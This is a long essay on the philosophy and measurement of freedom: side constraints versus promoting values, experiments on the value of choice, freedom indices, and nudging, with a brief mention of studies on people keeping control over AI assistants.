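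The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* argues that Rawls and Nozick dismiss utilitarianism too easily, because a utilitarian doesn't have to believe in a social super-person. She can start from the principle that less harm is better than more, whoever suffers it, and treat enduring the dentist to avoid worse pain later as the special case in which only one person is involved. To rule this out, Rawls and Nozick need the stronger claim that harms and benefits can be balanced only within a life, never between lives. Nozick did say this, but it seems to have implausible implications. Suppose a coastguard has one boat and can reach either a wreck with five survivors or a wreck with one. Neither rescue violates anyone's rights, and most people think she should go to the five. If nothing can be balanced between lives, the fact that more people would be saved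 is no reason for her to do so.

It is easier to accept the weaker claim that the five shopkeepers' month of freedom might count for something against the journalist's loss without automatically outweighing it. But this claim doesn't lead to Nozick's conclusion. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) finds an unjustified move in his discussion from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may show that the minister needs a much better reason than "five is more than one", but five hundred might still be reason enough.

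The argument has a second gap. Even if the shopkeepers' gain can't justify the journalist's loss, it doesn't follow that the minister would wrong him by imposing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick asserted this further claim without recognising that it was separate. He supported it by saying that using someone in this way fails to respect the fact that they are a separate person with only one life. His case therefore depends on what respect requires, and his ideas about that come from Kant.

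### Autonomy as something to respect

Immanuel Kant held that rational beings have dignity because they can govern themselves by principles of their own. He contrasted dignity with price, since a thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent and nothing is equivalent to a being with dignity. On this view, it is a mistake to count the journalist's self-government as one unit of a good and the shopkeepers' as five. Kant concluded that nobody may use a person merely as a means, even to protect other people who have the same dignity.

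*Autonomy, Value and the First Person* (Lillehammer, 2012) distinguishes three roles that autonomy can play in an argument of this kind. It can be a means to good outcomes, because people usually know their own interests best; an end, valuable for its own sake; or a constraint on how anyone may pursue good outcomes. If autonomy is only a means or an end, overriding one person's autonomy for the sake of more autonomy overall must always be legitimate in principle, so the journalist is protected only if autonomy is a constraint.

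Lillehammer also distinguishes autonomy as self-government from "choice autonomy", which is the absence of coercive interference with a choice between reasonable options and so resembles negative liberty. He allows that there may be no objection in principle to trading choice autonomy between people. He thinks self-government is different, because we show self-governing people a special kind of respect by not weighing their autonomy against other goods.

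This division fits ordinary judgements well. Ronald Dworkin's one-way street takes a little choice from some drivers to give more to others, but it doesn't treat anyone as a tool. Jailing a man for a month to please a mob takes over the direction of his life. However, the line between limiting people's options and directing their lives isn't sharp. A rule about where people may build affects their options and, for some, their plans for life. As Lillehammer says, the constraints may not be absolute either, since doctors may sometimes treat a person without consent if his life is at risk or he is a lethal threat to others.

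Respect of this kind is not a means of making people better off. In Lillehammer's example, you see a man about to buy an expensive toothpaste that is no better than the shop's own brand. You may try to talk him out of it, but you may not stop him. Mogensen goes further in *Once More Without Feeling*, arguing that a being's autonomy could merit respect even if nothing could be good or bad for that being.

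### Pettit's case for promoting

Philip Pettit, best known as a republican, is also a leading defender of the view that values call for promotion. His *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000) uses two kinds of pacifist to illustrate the difference between honouring a value and promoting it. One kind *honours* non-violence (he now prefers "instantiates") by being non-violent even if this leads to more violence in the world. The other kind promotes non-violence and would fight a war to end all wars. The Quakers and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War but disagreed about the Second.

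Promoters needn't be utilitarians, since they can promote respect for rights or any other pattern of behaviour that Kantians recommend. They also don't have to calculate before each decision. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, quotes the nineteenth-century utilitarian John Austin, who denied that a lover should kiss his mistress "with an eye to a common weal". If ministers who consider bargains with mobs usually make bad ones, a promoter could train them to refuse all such bargains automatically.

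Pettit's main argument for promoting starts from the idea that moral judgements are universal. It goes roughly like this:

1. If it is right for the minister not to lock up innocent people, it is right for anyone in similar circumstances.
2. To judge an act right is to have a reason to prefer that it be done.
3. She therefore has a reason to prefer that people in general don't lock up the innocent, as well as a reason to prefer that she doesn't.
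4. In some circumstances these preferences conflict, because the best way to get other people to follow the rule is to break it herself.
5. If she puts her own conduct first, she gives herself a special importance that the first step denied her.

A deontologist can avoid this problem by making "right" relative to the agent, like "prudent". I can agree that it would be prudent for you to sell your house without having any reason to want you to. Pettit thinks this move is possible but has a serious drawback. The journalist's friends could agree that it is right for the minister to refuse the bargain, but this would give them no reason to hope that she does.

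One of Pettit's own examples suggests that ordinary morality already accepts some of this drawback. He says the best way to get people to help their children may be to campaign for it and give too little attention to one's own. Most of us would think that a father who did this had failed his children, and that helping many other families didn't excuse him. His duty seems to be relative to him in just the way Pettit considers a drawback. The minister's case is less clear, because she has no closer relationship with the journalist than with the shopkeepers.

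Pettit adds in a later paper that "honouring" is really a form of promotion. If the minister thinks she should show respect in her own dealings rather than increase respect overall, she is promoting her own delivery of respect. This makes her refusal sound self-absorbed, as if she cared more about a clean record than about five people in a cellar.

### Pushing a man for the sake of autonomy

Pettit's argument concerns values in general. Richard Yetter Chappell argues that autonomy in particular gives no support to constraints. He makes the case in an essay called *Autonomy Consequentialism*, with the subtitle *Maximizing respect for others' self-regarding preferences*. (Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of acts depends on the value of their consequences.)

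Chappell's version of autonomy involves more than the number of options people have. He would let people make imprudent choices about their own lives, and he gives no weight to anyone's preferences about how other people live. Suppose a young man wants to leave a traditional religious community, and everyone else in it strongly wants him to stay. Their wishes would carry no weight against his, however many of them there are and however loving their motives. Their wishes would count if a curse would kill them once he left, because the wish not to die concerns their own lives. Liberals who reply to Sen's paradox by discounting nosy preferences rely on a similar idea.

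None of this leads to constraints. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. People often say that respect for autonomy forbids this, since the man should decide what happens to his body. Chappell replies that the five have wishes about what happens to their bodies too. Pushing the man gives five of the six people the future they want instead of only one, so it maximises autonomy, and by the same reasoning so does jailing the journalist.

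Chappell thinks there is a strong case for giving everyone a negative right not to be killed or used without permission, because such rights have good effects, and he doesn't recommend pushing strangers off bridges. A positive right, under which everyone else had to make sure your body fared as you wished, would be much harder to satisfy. In practice, then, he might well want a law that stopped the minister from making her bargain. But his reason would be that such laws protect people's lives and choices over time, and that reason would not apply if breaking the law really did no further damage.

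He also challenges Kantians to explain why treating people as ends requires their consent before we harm them or use their bodies, but not before we let them die. He suspects they assume this difference rather than derive it from the idea of consent.

The best Kantian answer is probably that pushing the man *uses* him, because his body is what stops the trolley. Leaving the five to die doesn't use them, since they would be in the same danger if no bystander existed. So the idea that a person is more than a tool does support a distinction between the two cases. The answer also applies to the minister, who would be using the journalist as something to trade. It works less well for harm that is only a side effect. If a rescuer can reach the five only by knocking someone off a narrow bridge, the rescuer has no use for that person and would prefer the bridge to be empty. Most people still think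 knocking the person off would be wrong. To explain this, a Kantian needs some further distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which is what Chappell asked for.

A second answer is that everyone can have the negative right at once. If all six people may veto being pushed, a bystander can respect every veto by standing still. If they could also veto being left to die, the bystander would have to override somebody. This makes the usual list of rights less arbitrary than Chappell suggests, because a veto that others must sometimes override isn't really a veto. But it doesn't show that the usual list is better for autonomy, since a promoter can say that these vetoes are worth little to the five people in the trolley's path.

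Chappell (2026) claims in *Replacing Unfortunate Norms* that either consequentialism is correct or morality is lamentable, in which case people of goodwill should coordinate against it. The footbridge case, in which pushing one person to their death saves five others, suggests why he might think so. Before six people know where they will be standing, each has a five-in-six chance of surviving if bystanders push and a one-in-six chance if they don't. All six therefore have a reason to prefer a norm of pushing, even if pushing is wrong.

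But if the six had actually agreed to such a norm, the man on the bridge would have consented, and many defenders of constraints would no longer object. If they hadn't, the argument has the same weakness as the deal between Prude and Lewd. It would have been sensible for him to agree, but he didn't, and that matters if the point of the constraint is to leave the decision to him.

### Vallentyne's case for constraints

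Consent is central to Peter Vallentyne's defence of constraints. In *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006), he argues that persons "are not merely means for the promotion of value". In his example, nobody may kill an innocent person against her will to make a million happy people slightly happier.

Vallentyne thinks a person must be able to waive a constraint, since its purpose is to respect her. A ban on killing that applied even when someone had freely asked to die would not respect her. He rejects such impersonal constraints and defends personal ones, which amount to rights. He is inclined to think that rights mainly protect the choices of adults who can govern themselves, but protect the interests of young children and some animals.

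He also examines whether a maximiser could get the same results by choosing the right theory of value. Treating a violation of rights as worse than any loss of welfare only produces the utilitarianism of rights again, on which one violation now is better than five later. To prevent this, the maximiser could add that an earlier violation is always worse than any number of later ones. The minister would then never violate a right today as long as she had some innocent alternative. Her behaviour would almost always match that of someone who accepted constraints, but only because she ranked one kidnapping on Monday as worse than five on Tuesday. It is hard to see any reason to accept that ranking other than that it gives the right answer.

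Vallentyne's reply to the paradox of deontology is that constraints don't exist to reduce the number of violations. Each constraint protects a particular person. If a violation were simply a bad event, it would make sense for the minister to cause one to prevent four, but she can't make up for what she does to the journalist by preventing similar things from happening to others. Her reason for refusing is a fact about the journalist rather than about herself, which also answers the charge that she only wants to keep a clean record.

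The reply is harder to defend when all the violations have the same victim. Suppose Smith will steal $100 from Jones several times in the future unless he steals $100 from him once today. Jones is better off if Smith steals from him today, and nobody else is involved, so the separateness of persons can't explain why it would be wrong. Vallentyne admits that this objection has force and leaves it unresolved. He could concede the point and keep his view, because constraints could have an exception for such cases and still protect the journalist. His whole argument relies on common-sense moral judgements that many consequentialists reject, and he calls his objections "merely presumptive at best".

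### Sen's middle position

Sen tried to combine the two approaches in *Rights and Agency* (1982). In what he called a goal-rights system, people judge outcomes partly by whether rights are fulfilled or violated, and choose their actions with those outcomes in mind. In his example, a gang plans to beat up a shopkeeper called Ali. Ali's friend Donna learns of the plan, but the police don't believe her. To find out where to warn Ali, she would have to break into the room of a man called Charles and go through his papers.

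If rights are only side constraints, Donna must stay out of Charles's room, because he has a right to privacy and she isn't the one attacking Ali. If only welfare matters, whether she should break in depends on the size of the gang and how much its members would enjoy the beating. Sen thought neither approach accounts for the obvious fact that a beating is a far worse violation than a search of someone's papers. In a goal-rights system, Donna can weigh the two violations against each other and break in.

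On its own, this would also allow the minister to jail the journalist. Sen therefore added that the value of an outcome can depend on who is judging it, especially on whether that person brought it about. Othello can't regard Desdemona's death as a bystander would, because he killed her. Similarly, the minister might judge it worse that she jails one innocent person than that a mob locks up five, even if an outsider ranks the outcomes the other way round. Her judgement could still change if the mob were threatening five hundred.

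This idea fits many people's reactions better than a strict constraint or a plain total. But Vallentyne objects to a simple version of it, in which an agent's own violations count above everything else. Suppose Jones can avoid killing four people later only by killing Smith now. All five killings would be his, so on this version he should kill Smith. Smith would die so that Jones commits fewer killings, and Vallentyne thinks this respects Smith no better than an ordinary total would. Sen's system has more flexible weights, but its structure doesn't rule out this result.

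Sen's addition also leaves a government with no single total to maximise. If the value of an outcome depends on who acts, the minister and her critics can agree on every fact and every weight and still rank the policies differently.

### From the most extensive liberty to an adequate scheme

Rawls was concerned with institutions rather than single decisions, and he first described the aim in terms that sound like maximisation. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), his first principle gave each person an equal right to the most extensive total system of basic liberties that everyone else could have too. The principle doesn't add up liberty across people, because nobody may have less so that others can have more, but it requires as much liberty as equality allows.

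The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that the idea of extent couldn't settle conflicts between basic liberties. Rawls had used the example of rules of debate, which stop people from speaking whenever they like and so make discussion possible. Hart pointed out that such rules protect a liberty that is more valuable than the freedom to interrupt, not one that is *more extensive*. Resolving a conflict between basic liberties requires a judgement about how much each one matters, even if people describe the result as more liberty.

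Onora O'Neill argued in 1980 that there is no single most extensive set of liberties. Suppose everyone could have freedom of speech, freedom of worship and either the liberty to walk across any land or the liberty to keep others off their own. Each set is as large as it can be, because adding the missing liberty would mean removing another, and neither set contains the other. Counting the liberties in each set faces O'Neill's other objection, that the count depends on how liberties are subdivided. If Carter's grid overcomes that objection, the two sets might differ in size, but a larger volume of possible movement seems a poor reason to favour walkers over landowners.

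Rawls accepted Hart's criticism and in 1982 changed the principle to an equal right to a "fully adequate scheme" of basic liberties. A scheme is adequate if it lets citizens develop and exercise a sense of justice and the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life good. Rawls said explicitly that the scheme isn't meant to maximise anything, including the exercise of these two capacities.

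After this change, officials no longer need to total up liberty, but they still have to judge how much protection for speech or movement is adequate. Raz's admission about how hard this is applies to Rawls too. The new principle at least makes clear what officials should be arguing about. They can ask whether people need the freedom to walk, or the freedom to keep people out, in order to think, vote and live by their own convictions. If they were looking for the most extensive liberty, they would have to settle which of those freedoms is larger.

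### The maximiser's own freedom

Someone with a duty always to maximise freedom has very little moral freedom of her own. At any moment only one act is permissible for her, unless two or more tie for producing the most freedom. Vallentyne thinks this counts against every theory that requires people to maximise any finely graded value.

This objection differs from the complaint that such theories ask for too much sacrifice. A theory that required people to do what was best for themselves would demand no sacrifice but leave them almost no choice. In *Consequentialist Options*, Suikkanen imagines an undemanding theory that only requires us to stay in bed and so leaves us no choice at all.

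The loss is easiest to see when little is at stake. In one of Suikkanen's examples, Ann and Ben are choosing between two television series. Neither minds which they watch, but one would give them twelve units of pleasure and the other nine. If people must maximise pleasure, it would be wrong for Ann to choose the second. She would still have full negative liberty, since no obstacle stands in her way, but she would not be morally permitted to choose it.

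Vallentyne's solution is to require only that consequences be good enough, within the limits set by constraints. Pettit replies that it is irrational to settle for less when more is just as easy to get. Suikkanen worries instead that an act could harm someone and still produce enough good overall to meet this standard. That is a serious problem for a theory without constraints, but Vallentyne's theory includes them.

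Suikkanen's own reply keeps the idea of making things go as well as possible. He argues that having several permissible options can improve the consequences of choosing one of them. A gift expresses affection partly because the giver chose it and didn't have to. Letting people decide for themselves also recognises that they are capable of it. In his example, Jill is wondering after breakfast what to do with her day. The last column of the table shows how much value the choice adds.

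| Jill's action | Value if morality requires it | Value if she chooses it from the list so far | Added by the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity work | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Going to Paris | 150 | 210 | 60 |
| Visiting her parents | 100 | 215 | 115 |
| … | … | … | … |
| Staying in bed | 20 | 240 | 220 |
| Ignoring a friend's call | −30 | 100 | 130 |

The list of permitted acts begins with charity work. Suikkanen adds the next act if choosing it from the longer list would be at least as good as choosing the worst act on the shorter list. Going to Paris passes this test, because 210 is more than 200, and so does visiting Jill's parents. Ignoring the call fails, because 100 is less than 240. She may therefore do anything from charity work to staying in bed.

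Suikkanen acknowledges that he picked the numbers to match common sense. They must follow an unusual pattern in which each act is worse in itself than the one before, but the value of choice grows fast enough to make up for it. He expects this growth to slow eventually and admits that it might slow too early to give people as many options as they think they have. A critic could also ask about someone who takes intense pleasure in being permitted to torture a baby. Suikkanen replies that such pleasure has little value compared with the harm, but he accepts that torture would be permissible if a demon would otherwise devastate billions of lives.

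A maximiser can also object that the usual rule still requires Jill to do the charity work. If having the full list adds 220 to whichever act she chooses, staying in bed is worth 240 and charity work is worth 420. Suikkanen avoids this only because his principle compares sets of permissions rather than acts. But no one can make an act morally permissible just because it would be good if it were, and he concedes that his comparisons involve situations that are strictly impossible. The argument seems more convincing for law. A legislature can decide whether to make charity work compulsory, and if freely given help is worth more than forced help, that is a reason to leave Jill the choice.

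## Experiments and indices that put numbers on freedom

Suikkanen invented his figures for how much value the freedom to choose adds to Jill's day. Experimental economists have tried to measure real ones by observing what people give up to make a decision themselves. But choosing usually also helps people get what they want. A diner who pays extra to order from the menu may only want to avoid being served fish. To measure the value of the choice itself, an experimenter has to remove every other reason for wanting it.

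### Keeping a decision or handing it over

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a two-part experiment to measure how much people value decision rights for their own sake. In the first part, one participant (the principal) has the right to run a project and can hand that right to another (the agent). Whoever holds the right chooses between two versions of the project and pays to make it more likely to succeed. The principal usually earns more from one version and the agent from the other.

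Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in a paper with the same main title, list the payoffs. In one of the ten games, a failed project pays each person 100 points. A success pays 180 to the person who prefers the chosen version and 140 to the other. A 40 per cent chance of success costs the person in charge 16 points, and a 60 per cent chance costs 36. A principal who keeps control does best on average by buying the 40 per cent chance, for an expected 116 points. If the agent takes over and buys the same chance, the principal earns less from a success but pays nothing, so her expected payoff is still 116.

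The principal states the lowest chance of success she would accept from the agent, and control passes to the agent automatically if the agent has chosen at least that much. A principal who cares only about her expected points should therefore say 40 per cent. If she says 60, she will give up control worth an expected 116 points only for an expected 124, so she puts a premium of 8 points, or about 7 per cent, on being in charge. She doesn't need to guess what the agent will do, so distrust is no reason to ask for more.

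She might still dislike risk, or care about what the agent earns. In the second part, she therefore values two lotteries whose outcomes neither person controls. One gives both people the same payoffs, with the same probabilities, as keeping control, and the other does the same for the worst handover she said she would accept. For each lottery, she states the smallest certain payment she would take instead. If she values the handover lottery more, the difference between the two payments is what she was willing to give up for control.

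Most principals were willing to sacrifice something, and the premium averaged about 17 per cent of the control lottery's value. Buffat and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original instructions and software, as part of a study with 210 participants, and found no significant difference from the original results. FORRT, which keeps a register of replications, lists theirs as successful.

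Buffat and colleagues also had pairs of people share the principal's role. Pairs who communicated well and agreed easily put little value on control, often not significantly more than zero. Pairs who quarrelled or barely communicated valued it about twice as much as individuals did. The researchers sorted the pairs afterwards, using chat logs and a questionnaire, so it isn't clear whether conflict makes people value control more or whether people who value control more get into conflicts.

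### Betting on yourself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a simpler choice. Participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and a winning bet paid $20. In the main version, participants previewed the questions and estimated everyone's chances before they knew about the bets. Someone who gives herself a 50 per cent chance and her partner 55 per cent loses $1 of expected winnings if she bets on herself.

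In the 2012 working paper, which reports on 108 participants, Owens and colleagues found that people in the main version bet on themselves 59.9 per cent of the time. People with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have done so half the time. Based on their own estimates, the participants should have bet on themselves 56.3 per cent of the time, so overconfidence explains about two-thirds of the excess. The researchers attribute the rest to a wish for control.

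The average participant gave up between $0.62 and $1.19 of expected winnings, or 8 to 15 per cent. But participants varied widely. Of the 69 people who followed a consistent rule, the stricter of two methods classed 45 as paying nothing for control, 18 as paying for it and 6 as paying to avoid it.

The size of the effect also depends on how the experimenters pose the choice. A separate group of 22 people, who chose between the bets without estimating any chances, bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time. The published paper compares a rate of 64.9 per cent with a predicted 56.4 per cent, a gap more than twice as large as in the main version of the working paper.

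Even the prediction may be too high. Experimenters often measure people's confidence by letting them bet either on themselves or on a random draw. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* reports that participants in one such test overstated their own chances by 18 per cent because they wanted control. If the quiz-takers did the same, some of their apparent overconfidence was a wish for control, and the true premium is larger.

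### People who pay not to choose

In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) started from the idea that someone who likes two lottery tickets equally shouldn't care who picks between them. They ran an online experiment with 1,422 people. For each person, they adjusted the prize on one ticket over ten choices to estimate the prize at which that person would like both tickets equally. They then asked what the person would pay to pick a ticket rather than let somebody else pick.

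On average, people would pay 5.0 per cent of the ticket's expected value. But the average again combines very different attitudes:

| Attitude | Share of participants | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 0 |
| Would pay not to choose | 27.1% | 9% |

When the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person, the average price fell by half. People seem to have been paying partly for freedom from someone else's decision, which is closer to negative liberty than to having more options. *Don't patronize me!* describes a related experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel, in which participants preferred other people not to affect their payoffs. But the average price was still above zero with the coin toss, so keeping others out can't be the whole explanation.

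Freundt and Herz (2025), in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found that the wish to choose was widespread in nine countries, but its strength varied greatly between them. Within countries, people who valued self-reliance had a stronger wish to choose. In the 2026 experiment, however, how much people would pay to choose had no relation to their answers on standard questionnaires about how much control they feel they have or want. A government could therefore reach quite different conclusions about who values freedom most, depending on whether it asked people or observed what they paid for.

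Recent studies of AI assistants have found a similar wish for control. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants often wanted an AI system to do much of a task while they kept oversight or the final decision. In a negotiation studied in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants who preferred an AI adviser to an AI that acted for them mostly said they wanted to stay in control. *Choose Your Agent* suggests that this preference may outweigh the financial gains from delegating, but this interpretation came afterwards, and the study did not measure the need for autonomy directly.

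### What a price can't settle

These experiments bear on whether freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake. Most people in the lottery experiment would pay for a choice that couldn't get them anything they liked better. That shows they want the choice, but Gustafsson could reply that they are making a mistake. Buffat and colleagues treat such a premium as a distortion that leads organisations to make worse decisions, while Owens and colleagues doubt that money given up for control is a loss in the same way as money lost through overconfidence.

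The price someone puts on making her own choice also doesn't establish whether other people may take that choice from her if they compensate her. If Lena would pay $1 to pick her own ticket, it doesn't follow that a stranger may pick for her against her will and hand her $1.10. Similarly, someone who would pay to avoid choosing between two lotteries hasn't agreed to let officials choose her doctor.

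Adding up prices across a population creates a further problem, because a rich person can pay more than a poor person for the same amount of control, and someone whose family has taught her to defer to others may offer nothing. A planner who gave each decision to the highest bidder would tend to give control to people who are wealthy or used to having their own way. The stakes in these experiments were also only a few dollars, so the results are weak evidence of what people would pay to stay out of prison.

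### Twenty-four jams

The best-known evidence that people can have too many options comes from a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop. In *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper offered shoppers either 6 or 24 jams. The larger display attracted 60 per cent of the people who passed it, compared with 40 per cent for the smaller one. But only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one. Overall, under 2 per cent of the people who passed the larger display bought a jar, compared with about 12 per cent for the smaller one.

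In another of their experiments, people chose a chocolate from 6 or 30 options, or had no choice. Those who chose from 6 were the most satisfied, and those with no choice were the least satisfied. This fits better with the idea that people need enough options than with the idea that they are better off without any.

Other researchers have not found a general effect of this kind. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with about 5,000 participants. The average effect of having more options was almost exactly zero, but the results varied widely, with more options putting people off in some experiments and helping in others.

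Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) tried to explain the variation in *Choice overload*, using 99 results from about 7,200 people. They found that overload is more likely when:

- the options are hard to compare
- the decision is difficult, for example because there is little time
- people don't already know what they like
- people are trying to pick one option and not just browsing

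The jam shoppers met at least some of these conditions, because Iyengar and Lepper had left out the most familiar flavours. If strawberry had been on display, someone who always buys it could have ignored the other 23 jars.

The conditions matter for policy because most of them can change while the options stay the same. A pension provider could sort sixty plans by cost and mark one as the default. People who wanted a different plan could still choose it, and everyone else would have much less to compare. Evidence of overload therefore supports presenting options better more strongly than banning them. It shows that people with 24 jams may get less out of their freedom than people with 6, but not that they are less free.

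### How an index scores a country

To build a national freedom index, its makers choose a list of freedoms, grade each country on them and combine the grades. The result doesn't depend on what people would pay for freedom.

*The Human Freedom Index* (Vásquez, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) defines freedom as negative liberty, "the absence of coercive constraint". The Cato Institute and the Fraser Institute, two think tanks that favour free markets, publish the index, which uses 87 indicators to score 165 countries and territories from 0 to 10. The indicators cover seven areas of personal freedom, such as religion, movement and expression, and five areas of economic freedom, such as trade, regulation and sound money. In the latest edition, which covers 2023, Switzerland came first and Iran 164th.

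Some of the areas fit the definition better than others. Inflation lowers a country's score for sound money, but it doesn't block people's actions the way a border guard does.

The 2017 Human Freedom Index averaged a country's scores for economic and personal freedom (Econlib, 2018). If the areas within each half count equally, each economic area makes up 10 per cent of the total and each personal area about 7 per cent. The Philippines scored 6.60 in the 2025 edition (BusinessWorld, *Philippines climbs in Human Freedom Index*). Under the 2017 rule, a 2-point improvement in freedom to trade would raise that to 6.80, almost the world average, while the same improvement in freedom of religion would raise it only to 6.74. The difference arises because the economic half is divided among fewer areas, and does not depend on anyone believing that trade matters more than religion.

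### Changing the weights

Counting all twelve areas equally would remove that difference, but it could also change how countries rank. For example, one country might score 9 for personal freedom and 6 for economic freedom, while another scores 7 and 8.2. The second country leads by 7.6 to 7.5 when the two halves count equally, but the first leads by 7.75 to 7.5 when the twelve areas count equally.

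Freedom House's *Freedom in the World* (2025) covers 195 countries and 13 territories. It uses two sets of weights at once. Freedom House, an American organisation, awards 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions. Political rights account for up to 40 points and civil liberties for up to 60, so civil liberties count for more in the total. But when Freedom House decides whether to class a country as Free, Partly Free or Not Free, it gives the two categories equal weight. Two invented countries show how much this can matter:

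| Country | Political rights (out of 40) | Civil liberties (out of 60) | Total (out of 100) | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 30 | 66 | 70% |
| B | 24 | 45 | 69 | 67.5% |

B has the higher total, but A is ahead once the categories count equally.

The *2025 State of World Liberty Index* (2025) leaves out political and electoral rights, which its maker gives as the main reason its ranking differs from Freedom House's. Berlin's liberal-minded despot could score well on this index and badly on Freedom House's, even if both organisations agreed on every fact about his country. Choosing what an index measures therefore involves taking a position in the philosophical dispute over which freedoms matter.

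A world average needs weights too. Vásquez and colleagues report that average freedom fell from 6.97 in 2019 to 6.81 in 2023, but this average gives Luxembourg the same weight as India. If Luxembourg gained a point and India lost half a point, the average would rise even though more than a billion people had become less free. The Cato Institute's summary of the same edition also gives a population-weighted trend, which peaks between 2005 and 2007. Someone who wants to maximise people's total freedom would need a population-weighted figure, and would have to assume that everyone in a country is equally free.

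Indices are more reliable when they track change. If a country's score falls in every area, it has become less free by the index's own standards, whatever the weights. The Cato Institute reports in *Global Human Freedom Remains Depressed Four Years after Pandemic Outbreak* (2025) that freedom fell in 121 of the 165 countries and territories after 2019. Most areas of freedom fell as well, so only unusual weights would turn the worldwide decline into an improvement. Readers need to compare years within one edition, because the list of indicators, which numbered 86 in the previous edition, changes.

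Vásquez and colleagues also find that the freest quarter of countries has an average income of $53,635 per person, compared with $14,201 for the least free quarter. This doesn't show that freedom makes countries rich, because wealth could pay for better courts and policing, which raise the score. Even if the freedoms it measures contribute to wealth, secure property and stable money might account for most of the effect, with freedom of religion adding very little.

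### The United Nations index of 1991

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) once published a human freedom index, which covered 88 countries and appeared in its 1991 *Human Development Report*. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq directed the report. The first report, in 1990, had ranked countries by income, education and life expectancy. The freedom scores came from Charles Humana's *World Human Rights Guide*, which graded countries on 40 rights and freedoms. UNDP gave a country one point for each freedom it protected and none for each it violated. Sweden and Denmark scored highest with 38 points, the United States scored 33 and Iraq scored 0.

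Many developing countries objected strongly, arguing that UNDP, which exists to help governments with development, had no mandate to grade them on freedom. Some feared that donors would tie aid to the scores. Critics also complained that the index relied on one writer's judgements and reflected Western values, for example by including the legality of homosexual acts between consenting adults. Humana's data described 1985, so the scores for Eastern European countries reflected the communist governments that had fallen in and after 1989.

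UNDP withdrew the index after one year. The 1992 report proposed a narrower index of political freedom but gave no scores for named countries, and later editions dropped that index too. Freedom House and the Cato Institute can publish rankings that offend governments because they don't need those governments' approval.

Newer data and several independent graders would have dealt with two of the objections. The complaint about Western values was harder to resolve. UNDP's scoring gave the legality of homosexual acts the same weight as freedom from torture, which is hard to defend. But leaving the question out, as some governments would have preferred, would also have been a judgement about how much that freedom matters, because it would have given it a weight of zero.

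## Government by optimisation and the place of dissent

A freedom index is only used to rate governments, but a government that adopts a score as its target, whether for freedom, health or savings, has to change what people do. It can often do this without forbidding anything, so people may keep every option they had and still have less say over how they live.

### Defaults that leave every option open

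*Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) makes the best-known case for steering people in this way. It describes the director of a company cafeteria who finds that the order of the food influences what people choose. She has to put something first. She could arrange the food to make her customers better off, arrange it at random, or try to make them as fat as possible, and hardly anyone would recommend the second or third. Changing people's choices without removing options or significantly changing what they cost later became known as nudging.

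Their main example is workplace pensions in the United States. Employees usually join a plan only if they fill in a form. Under automatic enrolment, they join unless they opt out. One study found that this change raised initial enrolment from 49 to 86 per cent. Nobody had to save, and the employer couldn't have avoided influencing people, because excluding them until they ask to join is also a default. Making everyone tick yes or no produces an enrolment rate between those of the two defaults, and some employees would rather not have to choose.

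Thaler and Sunstein also doubt that people gain much by choosing investments for themselves. In another study, researchers showed employees the retirement incomes they could expect from three unlabelled portfolios: their own, and two that matched the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20 per cent preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

One suggestion is that a planner who can't work out which default is best for people may pick the one that fewest people opt out of. The pension figures favour automatic enrolment, since 14 per cent of employees opted out of it and 49 per cent opted out of the other default. But if the two groups of employees were alike, about 37 in every 100 would have accepted either default, and their acceptance is very weak evidence of what they want.

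### Influence that doesn't change the options

Under both defaults, each employee can join the plan or stay out. A formula that counts options therefore gives the same score before and after the change, even though the default determines whether 37 in 100 of them join.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch think such influence can matter as much as losing an option. Gingerich (2015), in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, quotes their warning that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing". Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes their comparison between a driver who unhappily wears a seat belt because the law requires it and a man who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver still chooses from her limited options, while the man hardly seems to have made his own choice, even though he could have decided not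 to brush.

A pension form that explains how to opt out is a long way from a subliminal message. In a companion article, Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, accept that autonomy matters but call it "fanatical" to let it override every other consideration in cases like these. They think the freedom to opt out protects it well enough. They add that people often have no settled preference for a planner to override. Patients are much more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of patients are alive after five years than if they hear that 10 per cent are dead, and a doctor has to describe the risk somehow. (She could give both figures, which not every planner can do.)

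This is a good answer to anyone who thinks planners should have no influence at all, but it doesn't show that every kind of influence is equally acceptable. Thaler and Sunstein offer two explanations of why defaults work. Employees may take the default as a sign of what makes sense for most people, or they may just put off the paperwork. Thaler and Sunstein say it doesn't much matter for their purposes which explanation is right, but it does matter for autonomy. An employee who treats the default as advice has a reason for following it and can ask whether her employer is trustworthy, while one who never got round to the form hasn't decided anything. If many nudges work like advice, that would support the claim in The Philosophers' Magazine that nudging is not necessarily manipulative or disrespectful.

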